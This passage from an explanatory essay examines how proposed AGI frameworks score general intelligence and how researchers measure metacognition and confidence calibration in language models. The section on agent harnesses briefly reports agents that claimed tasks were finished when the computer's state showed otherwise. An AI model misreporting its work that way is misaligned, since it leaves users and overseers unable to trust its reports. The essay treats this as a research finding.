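where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, at $p = -1$ the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity only the lowest score matters. Because any single choice of $p$ would be arbitrary, Fourati averages over a range of them:

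$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp .$$

Fourati reports that GPT-5 scores 58% at $p = 1$ (one percentage point above the total in *A Definition of AGI*), 50% at $p = 0.5$, 16% at $p = 0$, and zero at $p = -0.5$ and below. The average over the whole range is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The true geometric mean is zero. The result is 16% because Fourati replaces any zero with a floor of one millionth of the full score, which keeps the formula from breaking down. With ten abilities, a floor a thousand times lower would halve the result, so the 16% mostly reflects the floor. The 24% is less sensitive to the floor because most of it comes from values of $p$ well above zero.

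A bigger difficulty is that the geometric mean is very sensitive to small differences at the bottom of the scale. If a grader had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, and its geometric mean from zero to 49%. Fourati considers this sensitivity a merit because it rewards developers for fixing the worst weakness. But graders assign these scores by hand and could easily be off by one point.

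The result also depends on how the abilities are divided. In McGrew's list of 16, long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together, GPT-5 would have had nine scores, including 20% for long-term memory, with an arithmetic mean of 61% and a geometric mean of 54%. It makes sense to separate the two because a language model can retrieve what it learned in training while storing nothing new. Still, the geometric mean is an unreliable guide to how general a system is if merging two categories raises it from zero to 54%.

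Fourati offers some outside support. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, and these results are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a different reasoning test. This evidence is thin because it covers only two models and uses a different test for each, and because there is no reason why the percentage of puzzles a model solves should equal a percentage of general intelligence.

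Whether one ability can make up for another surely depends on the abilities. Lasting memory is hard to replace, but hearing is less so. A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put their general intelligence at zero. This is absurd, because they can read instead of listening and lose little of their ability to think. No formula that treats all ten abilities alike can account for this difference, whatever the value of $p$, so following the advice to look at the profile seems better than using either total.

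### Google DeepMind's faculties and protocol

Burnell and colleagues avoid a grand total altogether. They also draw on more of psychology than intelligence testing, including brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. Their list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
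- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking

Two more combine several of these: problem solving and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues don't count mathematics as a faculty, though it accounts for a tenth of the points in *A Definition of AGI*. They don't count speed either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would record it on every task. They do treat learning and memory as separate faculties. A system that can recall old facts but can't take in a correction has failed at learning, while one that takes in the correction but loses it a week later has failed at memory.

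Testers would first give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that vary in format and difficulty. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the system's percentile within this sample for each faculty.

A system above the median on all ten faculties could match at least half of the sample on each one. Most people wouldn't meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger.

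The problem of averaging also arises within each faculty, where testers must combine the results of many tasks. Burnell and colleagues say that simple aggregation would work but that a statistical model of the tasks' difficulty might be more informative. The choice of method can change a score substantially. When Fourati replaced the weighted average within on-the-spot reasoning with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's score for that ability fell from 70% to 19%, because it had scored zero on one small part.

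Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a profile of any real system since it released the framework. With the release, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on the data science platform Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes, to build tests for the five faculties that most lacked them: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April 2026. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account of a benchmark for executive functions, says the motive was the difficulty of telling whether a model is solving a new problem or matching it to something in its training data. In November, Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, introduced a set of 544 prompts for testing how reliable language models are. This separate benchmark doesn't supply the ten percentiles or the human sample that a profile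 needs.

### Whether human categories fit machines

Both frameworks assume that categories found in people also make sense for AI systems. CHC theory is based on factor analysis, which finds the ways people differ from one another. A factor analysis of cars might find factors for size and power, but never one for having wheels, because all cars have them. An ability that every adult has to the same degree would likewise not show up in the correlations between tests, yet a machine might lack it. Burnell and colleagues' framework is less exposed to this problem, since experiments and studies of brain damage can reveal abilities that all healthy people share.

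Krakauer ran the analysis on 39 language models, using 14 benchmarks as the tests. Among the 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, one general factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with a typical 40 to 60% in people. In an earlier analysis of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a general factor accounted for 66%. So models also have something like $g$, at least in the statistical sense.

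But the resemblance may not mean much, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which alone makes all the scores rise together. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping text and that developers work to improve their scores on known benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for four released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, though four models are far too few to show it.

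Judging by GPT-5's scores, machine abilities may divide along different lines from human ones. It earned 4 points (40%) for working memory, with full marks for text, none for sound, a quarter of the marks for images and half for tasks that mix them. In an experiment described in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), several models took adapted parts of a standard IQ test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. They scored at or above the 98th percentile for working memory and below the 1st for perceptual reasoning. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ from those in *A Definition of AGI*. But they suggest that "working memory" covers abilities that can differ widely within a model. For a language model, whether the material is text or pictures may matter more than whether the task calls for memory or reasoning.

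Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability its name suggests. Burnell and colleagues list it among the main sources of uncertainty in any profile. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that validity belongs to a particular claim based on a score, not to the test itself. A model that succeeds on a set of legal questions could be described as "good at legal reasoning" or as "good at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". Both descriptions fit its results on the set, but they predict different results when a lawyer asks for research on current law. Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because of how they worked. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

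Testers can often infer a person's broader ability from a test score because past studies have followed people with similar scores into school and work. Most of the comparable evidence for AI systems has yet to be collected. Burnell and colleagues say they have good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice, but acknowledge that studies still have to show it.

#### Tools and memory aids

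The two frameworks differ on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A model with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and stops working once a task has built up days or weeks of material, and that search can't replace a memory that grows with experience.

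Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system with its built-in tools, but they recognise that these tools can stop a test from measuring the intended ability. For example, if a system is allowed to search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures searching rather than memory. As a partial remedy, they propose giving the human participants the same tools.

The choice of harness can change a result greatly. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the second harness a contortion, but their objection can be tested, at least for memory. If notes are a poor substitute for real storage, a system that relies on them should do worse as the delay and the amount of material grow. Testers could check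 this by running the memory tasks over weeks instead of hours.

#### Abilities that people lack

Burnell and colleagues accept that their list has no proper place for some AI abilities, such as measuring distances with lasers or producing a detailed picture directly. Language models also read differently from people. They take in text as tokens without having to see any letters, which is easier in one way but causes trouble with spelling. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

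A scale based on human abilities also can't measure performance beyond the human range. *A Definition of AGI* already gives GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so a model that solved problems no mathematician had solved could score no higher. Percentiles have the same limit, since a system can't beat more than 100% of the sample. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a machine has every ability that people have, but it makes both frameworks poor at tracking a system that far surpasses people in some respects and lags in others.

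### Self-knowledge in the two lists

Burnell and colleagues include metacognition in their list of ten faculties, and it is one of the five for which they found the largest gap in existing tests. Hendrycks and colleagues have no item for it. They discuss other limitations, including bodily abilities, the focus on English, the narrow choice of knowledge questions and the weights, but not this omission. They explain that they spread social skills across knowledge, vision and reasoning, but give no similar explanation for self-monitoring.

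The omission probably comes from the tests behind CHC theory. Factor analysis can only find abilities that somebody has tested, and intelligence tests usually score people's answers without recording how sure they were.

Two of their items come close. One asks a system to describe the strategy that won Napoleon a campaign in South Africa, where Napoleon never fought. A system that could detect a gap in its knowledge might pass, but so might one that simply knew where Napoleon had fought. The other item, worth a single point, is a card-sorting test in which the player must work out an unstated rule after being told only "right" or "wrong". The player has to change approach after a mistake, but doesn't have to notice the mistake alone because the tester points it out. GPT-5 scored zero on both items.

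A future system could therefore score 100% and count as AGI without anyone having checked whether it can tell a sound answer from a bad one on problems harder than those in the test. Under Burnell and colleagues' framework, evaluators would still need to measure one more faculty, metacognition.

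## What metacognition means

Psychologists studied people's judgements about their own memory before they had the word "metacognition". In 1965, Josef Hart tested the feeling of knowing a name that won't come to mind, and showed that people can use this feeling to predict fairly reliably whether they will remember the name. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) credits the child psychologist John Flavell with coining the word in the 1970s, by analogy with "metalanguage", a language for talking about another language.

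In 1979, Flavell defined metacognition as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena", such as attention, memory and problem-solving. He also distinguished lasting metacognitive knowledge, such as knowing that you are bad with names, from passing metacognitive experiences, such as sensing that you didn't follow the last paragraph. The definition does not specify how knowing about your own thinking changes that thinking.

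### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) proposes a mechanism that divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as recalling a date, and the meta level holds a model of how that work is going. Monitoring carries information up from the object level to update the model, and control carries information down to make the object level start, continue or stop an activity. The paper compares this to a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control.

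The relation runs one way, because the object level has no model of the meta level. Two department heads who discuss each other's departments are equals, so neither is "meta" to the other. Nelson and Narens also describe a "spylike" mechanism that monitors without controlling. Control without monitoring is possible too, but then the meta level gets no information about the effects of its control.

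The meta level's model can be wrong. Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as data to explain, much as someone who studies optics may examine a telescope to find out where it distorts instead of using it to see the stars. A distorted report still matters because the person may act on it. The same caution is sensible when a language model outputs "I am 90% sure." Researchers have to find out what produced that output and how well it predicts success.

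### A student revising for an exam

Nelson and Narens illustrate their theory with a college student preparing for an exam. Suppose the subject is history and the exam is a week away.

The student starts with some metacognitive knowledge. They know that they forget dates quickly but remember causes well, and that testing themselves works better for them than rereading. So they decide to learn the dates more thoroughly tonight than the exam requires, to allow for a week of forgetting.

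Students monitor their own learning. Before they start, they judge which topics will be hard. As they work, they cover the page, recall that the Peace of Westphalia was in 1648, and judge whether they will still know it next week, which psychologists call a judgement of learning. If the date won't come, a student may still have a feeling of knowing it. Nelson and Narens report that these three kinds of judgement don't correlate highly with one another, so a student could be good at one and poor at another.

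Control means acting on the judgements. The student spends longer on the treaties, switches from rereading to self-testing, and stops studying the dates they think they have learned.

The loop can fail even when every part of it is running. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, researchers told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. The students then recalled only 49% of the items. They stopped studying when they felt ready, so control followed monitoring, but the monitoring was very inaccurate. One likely reason is that people judge an item while it is still in short-term memory, where it is easy to recall. Preliminary results suggested that people judge more accurately if they wait a little first.

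### An agent fixing a program

An AI agent repairing a faulty program can go through a similar loop. At the object level, it reads the code, forms a theory about the fault and writes a change. Its metacognitive knowledge might include the fact that its training data predates the latest version of a software library. It monitors its work if it detects that its theory doesn't explain why the fault appears only for some users, and lowers its estimate that the repair will work. It exercises control if it then reads the library's current documentation, runs a small experiment to test the theory, or asks the user a question.

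If three repairs based on the same theory of a fault have failed, the failures are evidence about the theory as well as the program. An agent that concludes from them that it has probably misunderstood the fault is monitoring its own thinking. An agent that only responds to each error message with another small edit may not be, because it can do that without assessing its own reasoning.

Judgements of learning apply less well to the agent. The student is trying to change what they will remember next week, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. The closest equivalent is perhaps judging whether its saved notes would let it resume the job tomorrow.

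### The branches in Google DeepMind's taxonomy

Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control, and split each into narrower abilities. The examples here apply their list to the agent.

| Branch | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | of limitations | the agent has the information that it makes slips in long calculations |
| Knowledge | of how it learns | it has the information that worked examples help it more than descriptions do |
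| Knowledge | of what is in its memory | it can tell that it has the outline of a library but not the details |
| Knowledge | of its habits | it can report that it tends to rewrite more code than the user asked for |
| Monitoring | confidence calibration | it gives repairs a 60% chance, and about 60% of them work |
| Monitoring | judgements of learning | it judges whether it understands unfamiliar code well enough to edit it |
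| Monitoring | error monitoring | it detects that it misread a variable's name two steps ago |
| Monitoring | source judgements | it can tell whether a detail came from a file or from its training |
| Control | error correction | it redoes the steps that relied on the misread name |
| Control | choice of learning strategy | it stops rereading files it understands and turns to one it doesn't |

Source judgements matter because a language model can write a function name it made up as fluently as one it found in a file. If it can't tell them apart, it has little basis for deciding which to look up.

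The faculties on the list overlap. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of world knowledge, and that control sometimes counts as an executive function. A model could correctly describe itself as overconfident without monitoring itself, because its training text included papers about overconfident language models. Of the three branches, monitoring therefore overlaps least with the other faculties, and tests of it seem the hardest to pass by knowing general facts about AI.

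### How the meaning has changed

In 2023, Morris and colleagues gave three examples of metacognitive tasks for an AGI benchmark: learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe, want and intend. Three of them (Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg) also co-wrote the 2026 taxonomy, where learning is a separate faculty and theory of mind belongs to social cognition. Only the choice of a learning strategy remains under metacognition from the first example. The taxonomy has no entry for knowing when to ask for help, though an agent that did this well would combine calibration, control and knowledge of its limits.

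The change affects how to read older claims. For example, the system in the discussion of definitions solved open problems but kept nothing between sessions. Its failure to keep new skills could count as a metacognitive weakness in the terms of 2023, but in those of 2026 it is a weakness in learning or memory. The system might still be excellent at judging its own answers.

The earlier grouping had some support in psychology, where, as Morris and colleagues noted, theory of mind is only sometimes classed as metacognitive. In a 1975 paper quoted in OECS, Flavell and Henry Wellman called metacognition "naturally a form of social cognition". On this view, people understand their own minds as they understand minds in general, so young children shouldn't be metacognitive until they can attribute mental states to themselves, at around five.

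Later experiments count against this. In one, three-year-olds could skip questions in a memory task, and did better on those they accepted than on those they skipped. In another, 20-month-olds turned to a caregiver for help when they couldn't remember where a toy was. Some researchers still hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only if it takes the form of an explicit judgement about one's own mind, and they attribute the behaviour of infants and animals to simpler kinds of learning. But the results make it reasonable to test self-monitoring separately from theory of mind, as the 2026 taxonomy does.

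Papers on language models use the word more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Many papers use the term for a model simply reflecting on an answer and then revising it. One paper in the survey uses "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is correct. Another defines "meta-reflection" as maintaining performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change, and requires observable signs of this. A model could have metacognitive confidence without any control, while meta-reflection is mostly about control.

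Published taxonomies also vary. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies self-correction as metacognitive monitoring, though in Nelson and Narens's scheme it would be control. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) adds critical thinking and groups' ability to regulate their thinking together. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) criticizes language model research for borrowing these terms without the formal frameworks that made them precise.

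Revision by itself is weak evidence of monitoring. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, then changes 20 answers when prompted to review its work. If 14 of those 20 were right and 6 were wrong, the model did no better at finding errors than it would have by picking answers at random. If 18 were wrong, it was clearly detecting some of its errors. A paper that reports only the accuracy before and after the review may not show which of these happened. Liu and colleagues warn against confusing metacognition with simple reflection, although they include papers that confuse the two because they want to cover the whole field.

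### Related abilities

Reasoning belongs to the object level. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) distinguishes activities such as retrieving information or weighing alternatives from observing and regulating those activities as we carry them out. A language model's chain of thought can contain both. In the coffee bean riddle, "coffee is ground, so it fits the clue" would be reasoning, while "I chose sugar before checking the last clue" appears to be a remark about reasoning, though it could be an imitation of similar remarks in the training text. If a model redoes a sum, the second attempt is still arithmetic, but deciding that this sum, and not the others, needed another look is metacognitive.

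Meta-learning means getting better at learning, usually by training on many different tasks so that the next one takes less practice. Liu and colleagues found that many papers on metacognition in language models are about meta-learning. But a system can learn quickly without any estimate of how well it is doing, just as a student who learns languages easily may be very bad at predicting their own exam marks.

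Correction by an outside checker is different again. When a compiler rejects a program, the agent can respond to a reliable signal that something is wrong, but it didn't produce that signal. It also can't count on getting one, because a compiler will accept a program that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. For that kind of mistake, the agent has to rely on its own judgement or somebody else's.

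Consciousness is harder to separate from metacognition. Liu and colleagues say that metacognition doesn't necessarily require consciousness. Van Duijn and colleagues add that consciousness doesn't seem to require metacognition either, since most animals do poorly on metacognition but plausibly have feelings. But according to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state becomes conscious when a metacognitive mechanism monitors it. If such a theory is right, the right kind of self-monitoring in a machine would be some evidence of consciousness. Some psychologists also hold that human metacognition depends on conscious feelings, such as the feeling of knowing. Burnell and colleagues don't need to settle this dispute because they define each faculty by what a system can do.

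### Hard cases

#### A thermostat

A feedback loop alone doesn't make something metacognitive, because even a thermostat has one. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on if the room is too cold, and then measures again. This closely resembles the "test-operate-test-exit" loop that George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in 1960, which OECS presents as a forerunner of Nelson and Narens's theory.

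A thermostat doesn't have metacognition because it tracks a room's temperature, which isn't a cognitive process. Psychologists have had a similar argument about keeping one's balance. Critics of the view that unconscious feedback is enough for metacognition ask why balance doesn't qualify. Defenders of the view answer that metacognition assesses the quality of activities such as remembering and solving problems.

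A slightly more advanced thermostat is harder to classify. Suppose it has two sensors, detects that one has become unreliable, and stops using it. It is assessing its own information and acting on the result. If metacognition is defined by function alone, the thermostat may have a very small amount of it. People who think metacognition requires conscious feelings or explicit judgements would say it has none.

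#### The same accurate confidence for every answer

A model that gets 70% of questions right could attach a confidence of 70% to every answer. The figure would be accurate on average, and it would show that the model, or whoever trained it, has correct information about the model's general ability. In the taxonomy, this is knowledge of limitations rather than monitoring, because nothing about the individual answer affects the number.

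A model that gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right is well calibrated across the test, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 30 wrong answers. A user with time to check only 30 answers could do no better than choose at random, and would find about 9 of the errors. With perfect monitoring, the model would give every wrong answer lower confidence than any right one, and the user would find all 30. Because a model can be well calibrated without being able to separate right answers from wrong ones, researchers measure the two abilities separately.

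Varying the confidence isn't always enough either. Researchers had this problem in experiments where animals could decline difficult trials. An animal that declines may be unsure, or it may have learned that a certain kind of picture usually leads to a penalty. Computer simulations showed that either could produce the observed behaviour. A model that developers have trained to answer "I don't know" raises the same doubt. It might be responding to its own uncertainty, or it might have learned to give that answer to questions about obscure people. Someone who watched many conversations could learn that rule without any access to the model.

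#### A model that flags its error but repeats it

If an agent reports that its last edit broke the program and then makes the same edit again, it is monitoring its errors but not controlling its behavior. Nelson and Narens call such a mechanism spylike. Under Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy, the agent would get credit for error monitoring but not for error correction. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) identifies the same gap in current agents, which may have signals about their own reliability but fail to use them when choosing what to do.

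Some repeated mistakes come from a lack of knowledge rather than a failure of control. A student taking a history exam may know that an answer is wrong but not know enough history to write a better one. Even with good control, the most they can do is leave a blank or move on to another question. Similarly, it is fair to fault an agent for repeating a mistake it can't correct only if it had an alternative, such as stopping to ask for help.

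It can also be hard to establish that a model monitored its answers. Cacioli asked 20 models, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Five kept nearly every answer, right or wrong, on all the tests. Cacioli calls this pattern consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring. To tell the two apart, researchers would need separate evidence that the model had detected its errors.

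*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) describes roughly the opposite failure in small open models. The models' stated confidence didn't reflect errors in their reasoning. When the researchers inserted an expression of uncertainty at the point of an error, the models could backtrack and fix the error. But they also backtracked when the same expression followed a correct step, and their results got much worse. The models could respond to a warning but couldn't tell whether it was justified. The paper leaves open why they gave no warning themselves. They may have been unable to check the mathematics, or they may have had some internal sign of uncertainty that didn't affect the confidence number they stated.

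#### An agent whose harness does all the checking

Suppose the model in an agent never checks its own work, but the harness runs the tests after every edit, undoes edits that fail, and calls a person after five failures. The model has no metacognition, but the agent as a whole might. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that metacognition may arise in a whole system rather than in any single model. They mention agents that reported tasks as finished when the state of the computer showed otherwise. People often make such checks out of habit, but developers have to build them into an agent.

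Whether a harness counts as part of a system's metacognition depends on what it checks. If it only runs tests on the program, it is an outside checker packaged with the model. If it tracks whether the model's reasoning still agrees with the documents the model has retrieved, and sends the model back when they diverge, one part of the system is monitoring and controlling the thinking of another. That fits Nelson and Narens's description of metacognition quite well, even though a person wrote the upper level.

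An experiment in *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) falls between these two. Wang gave 16 models tasks that included work in subjects where they had earlier scored poorly. Left to themselves, the models attempted and got wrong 60% of that work. Showing them their earlier scores made no significant difference. When an outside program used the scores to decide what the models could attempt alone, the figure fell to 14%. Some of this improvement is automatic, because work that a model hands over doesn't count as a failure, and a program that handed over everything would have a failure rate of zero. The program also resembles the model with constant confidence, because it had an accurate record for each subject but couldn't tell good answers from bad ones within a subject.

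If testers assess the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, the harness's checks count towards the system's metacognition, so a result is hard to interpret without a description of the harness. A harness can only run the checks its designers thought of. If the agent has misunderstood what the user wanted, its work may still pass every test, and the agent will report that the job is done unless the model itself detects the misunderstanding.

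## Whether AI systems know when they are right

To test whether a model can detect its own mistakes, researchers usually get a confidence number from it for each answer and compare those numbers with how often the answers were right. The results depend a good deal on how they get the numbers and how they score them.

### Getting a confidence score from a model

If a language model gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.9, a researcher can take 90% as its confidence in that answer. This works for short answers, but a long answer could be worded in many ways, so a low probability may reflect the choice of words rather than doubt about the facts. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes one way around this, in which the researcher asks the model to assess an answer and compares the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false".

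Token probabilities are less useful for reasoning models. Moran and Whiting (2026) point out in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that by the time such a model reaches its final answer, its reasoning has largely fixed what the answer will be. So the last token can have a probability near 1 even if the model would have reached a different answer on another run. Some companies also don't release the probabilities.

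Researchers can instead ask the model for a percentage. Anyone can do this with any chatbot, but the answers are crude. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, several older models answered 2,487 questions from a US medical dataset. Their typical stated confidence ranged from 90% for Llama 3.1 to 100% for GPT-3.5, and stayed above 80% whether the answer was right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but more likely to exceed 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. The scale also matters. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which over 75% of confidence ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values, while a scale of 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

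A third method is to ask the model the same question many times. If 14 of 20 answers agree, the confidence is 70%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes 20 times as much computation as asking once, and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. It also fails when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

In an influential early paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were reasonably well calibrated overall. Prasad and Nguyen, in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), cite this as evidence about pre-trained models before any further training, and note that later work found worse calibration after training on human preferences. Almost everyone uses models trained this way, so the 2022 result isn't a good guide to the confidence users see.

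### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of success. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| ,$$

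where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. An ECE of zero means that in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy.

Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

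Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A reports 70% confidence in every answer. Model B reports 99% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 96.3% |
| ECE | 0 | 27.7 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Model B gives 99% confidence to its 70 right answers and 90% to its 30 wrong ones, so its confidence identifies every error even though it is badly overconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 90 = 27.7 points if the two confidence levels are binned separately, and 26.3 points if a single bin covers everything from 90% to 100%.

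The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rewards both calibration and sensitivity, but here it slightly favours Model A, even though B's confidence is far more informative. Anyone with a record of B's past answers could learn to read 99% as "right" and 90% as "wrong", and B's confidence would then score perfectly on every measure. No such correction can help A, because it would change every number in the same way. Poor calibration is therefore often easier to fix than poor sensitivity, if new questions resemble the old ones. A user without that record who trusts any answer given above 80% confidence would still accept all of B's mistakes.

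### Separating self-knowledge from skill

AUROC also has a weakness, because it partly depends on how good a system is at the task. To separate skill at a task from the ability to tell when one is right, psychologists use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from uncertain evidence.

Imagine a system that has to judge whether statements are true or false, with equal numbers of each. The theory treats its evidence about each statement as a single number. For true statements the numbers follow one bell curve, and for false statements another of the same width but centred lower. The system answers "true" if the number is above the midpoint between the curves. Its skill, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations:

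$$d' = z(H) - z(F) .$$

Here $H$ is the share of true statements that the system labels true, $F$ is the share of false statements that it labels true, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A system with an $H$ of 84% and an $F$ of 16% is right 84% of the time. For this system, $z(H) = 1$ and $z(F) = -1$, so $d' = 2$.

The system can use the same evidence to score its confidence, because a number far from the midpoint is less likely to come from the wrong curve. If its confidence used all of that evidence, it would have an AUROC of about 0.80. A less skilled system with a $d'$ of 1.2 would be right 73% of the time, and its AUROC would be only about 0.69, even if its confidence also used all of its evidence.

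Meta-$d'$ expresses the quality of confidence on the same scale as skill. It is the $d'$ that a system with ideal confidence would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings. The M-ratio compares this with actual skill:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} .$$

A system with $d' = 2$ and meta-$d' = 1.2$ is right 84% of the time, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as ideal confidence would in a system that is right 73% of the time. Its M-ratio is 0.6, which means that its confidence doesn't reflect much of the evidence behind its answers. It doesn't mean that its confidence is right 60% of the time. Both this system and the less skilled one have an AUROC of about 0.69, but the less skilled one has an M-ratio of 1 because its confidence makes full use of weaker evidence. The M-ratio can exceed 1 if confidence draws on information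 that played no part in the answer, such as a mistake the system notices afterwards.

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cacioli in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked models in opposite orders. They also report M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 in a study that used token probabilities, and about 0.62 to 0.92 in one that used stated confidence. The first study tested small open models and the second included leading commercial ones, so how confidence was measured may not explain the whole difference. But the lower M-ratios for stated confidence fit the other evidence that it leaves out information the model has.

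The M-ratio suits tasks with two possible answers. Most of what people ask language models is open-ended, and Liu and colleagues say researchers have yet to extend the method to such questions. Studies of models therefore mostly report calibration, AUROC or a simpler measure.

More accurate models don't always have better self-knowledge, whatever the measure. In Cacioli's tests of 20 models, GLM-5 ranked first in accuracy but ninth in sensitivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth in accuracy and second in sensitivity. Cacioli calls the two rankings approximately inverted, though ninth out of 20 is still in the top half.

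### Confidence after doing the work

People often judge their performance better after a task than before it, because they have noticed which parts were hard. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots' judgments also improve this way. It compared chatbots with people in five studies, three of which collected estimates of the total score before and after the task.

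In one study, 164 people played a game like Pictionary, naming 20 quick sketches. ChatGPT and Gemini each played 30 times. In another, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up, such as whether more than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in a season. In the last, another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that wasn't online. ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models each took the trivia and university tests 100 times.

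The table gives the average gap between the estimated and actual number of right answers, before and after the task.

| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University facts (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
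| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

Gemini predicted that it would name 10 of the 20 sketches, named fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. ChatGPT scored 12.5, about as well as people did, but its estimate also rose, from 13 before the game to 16 afterwards.

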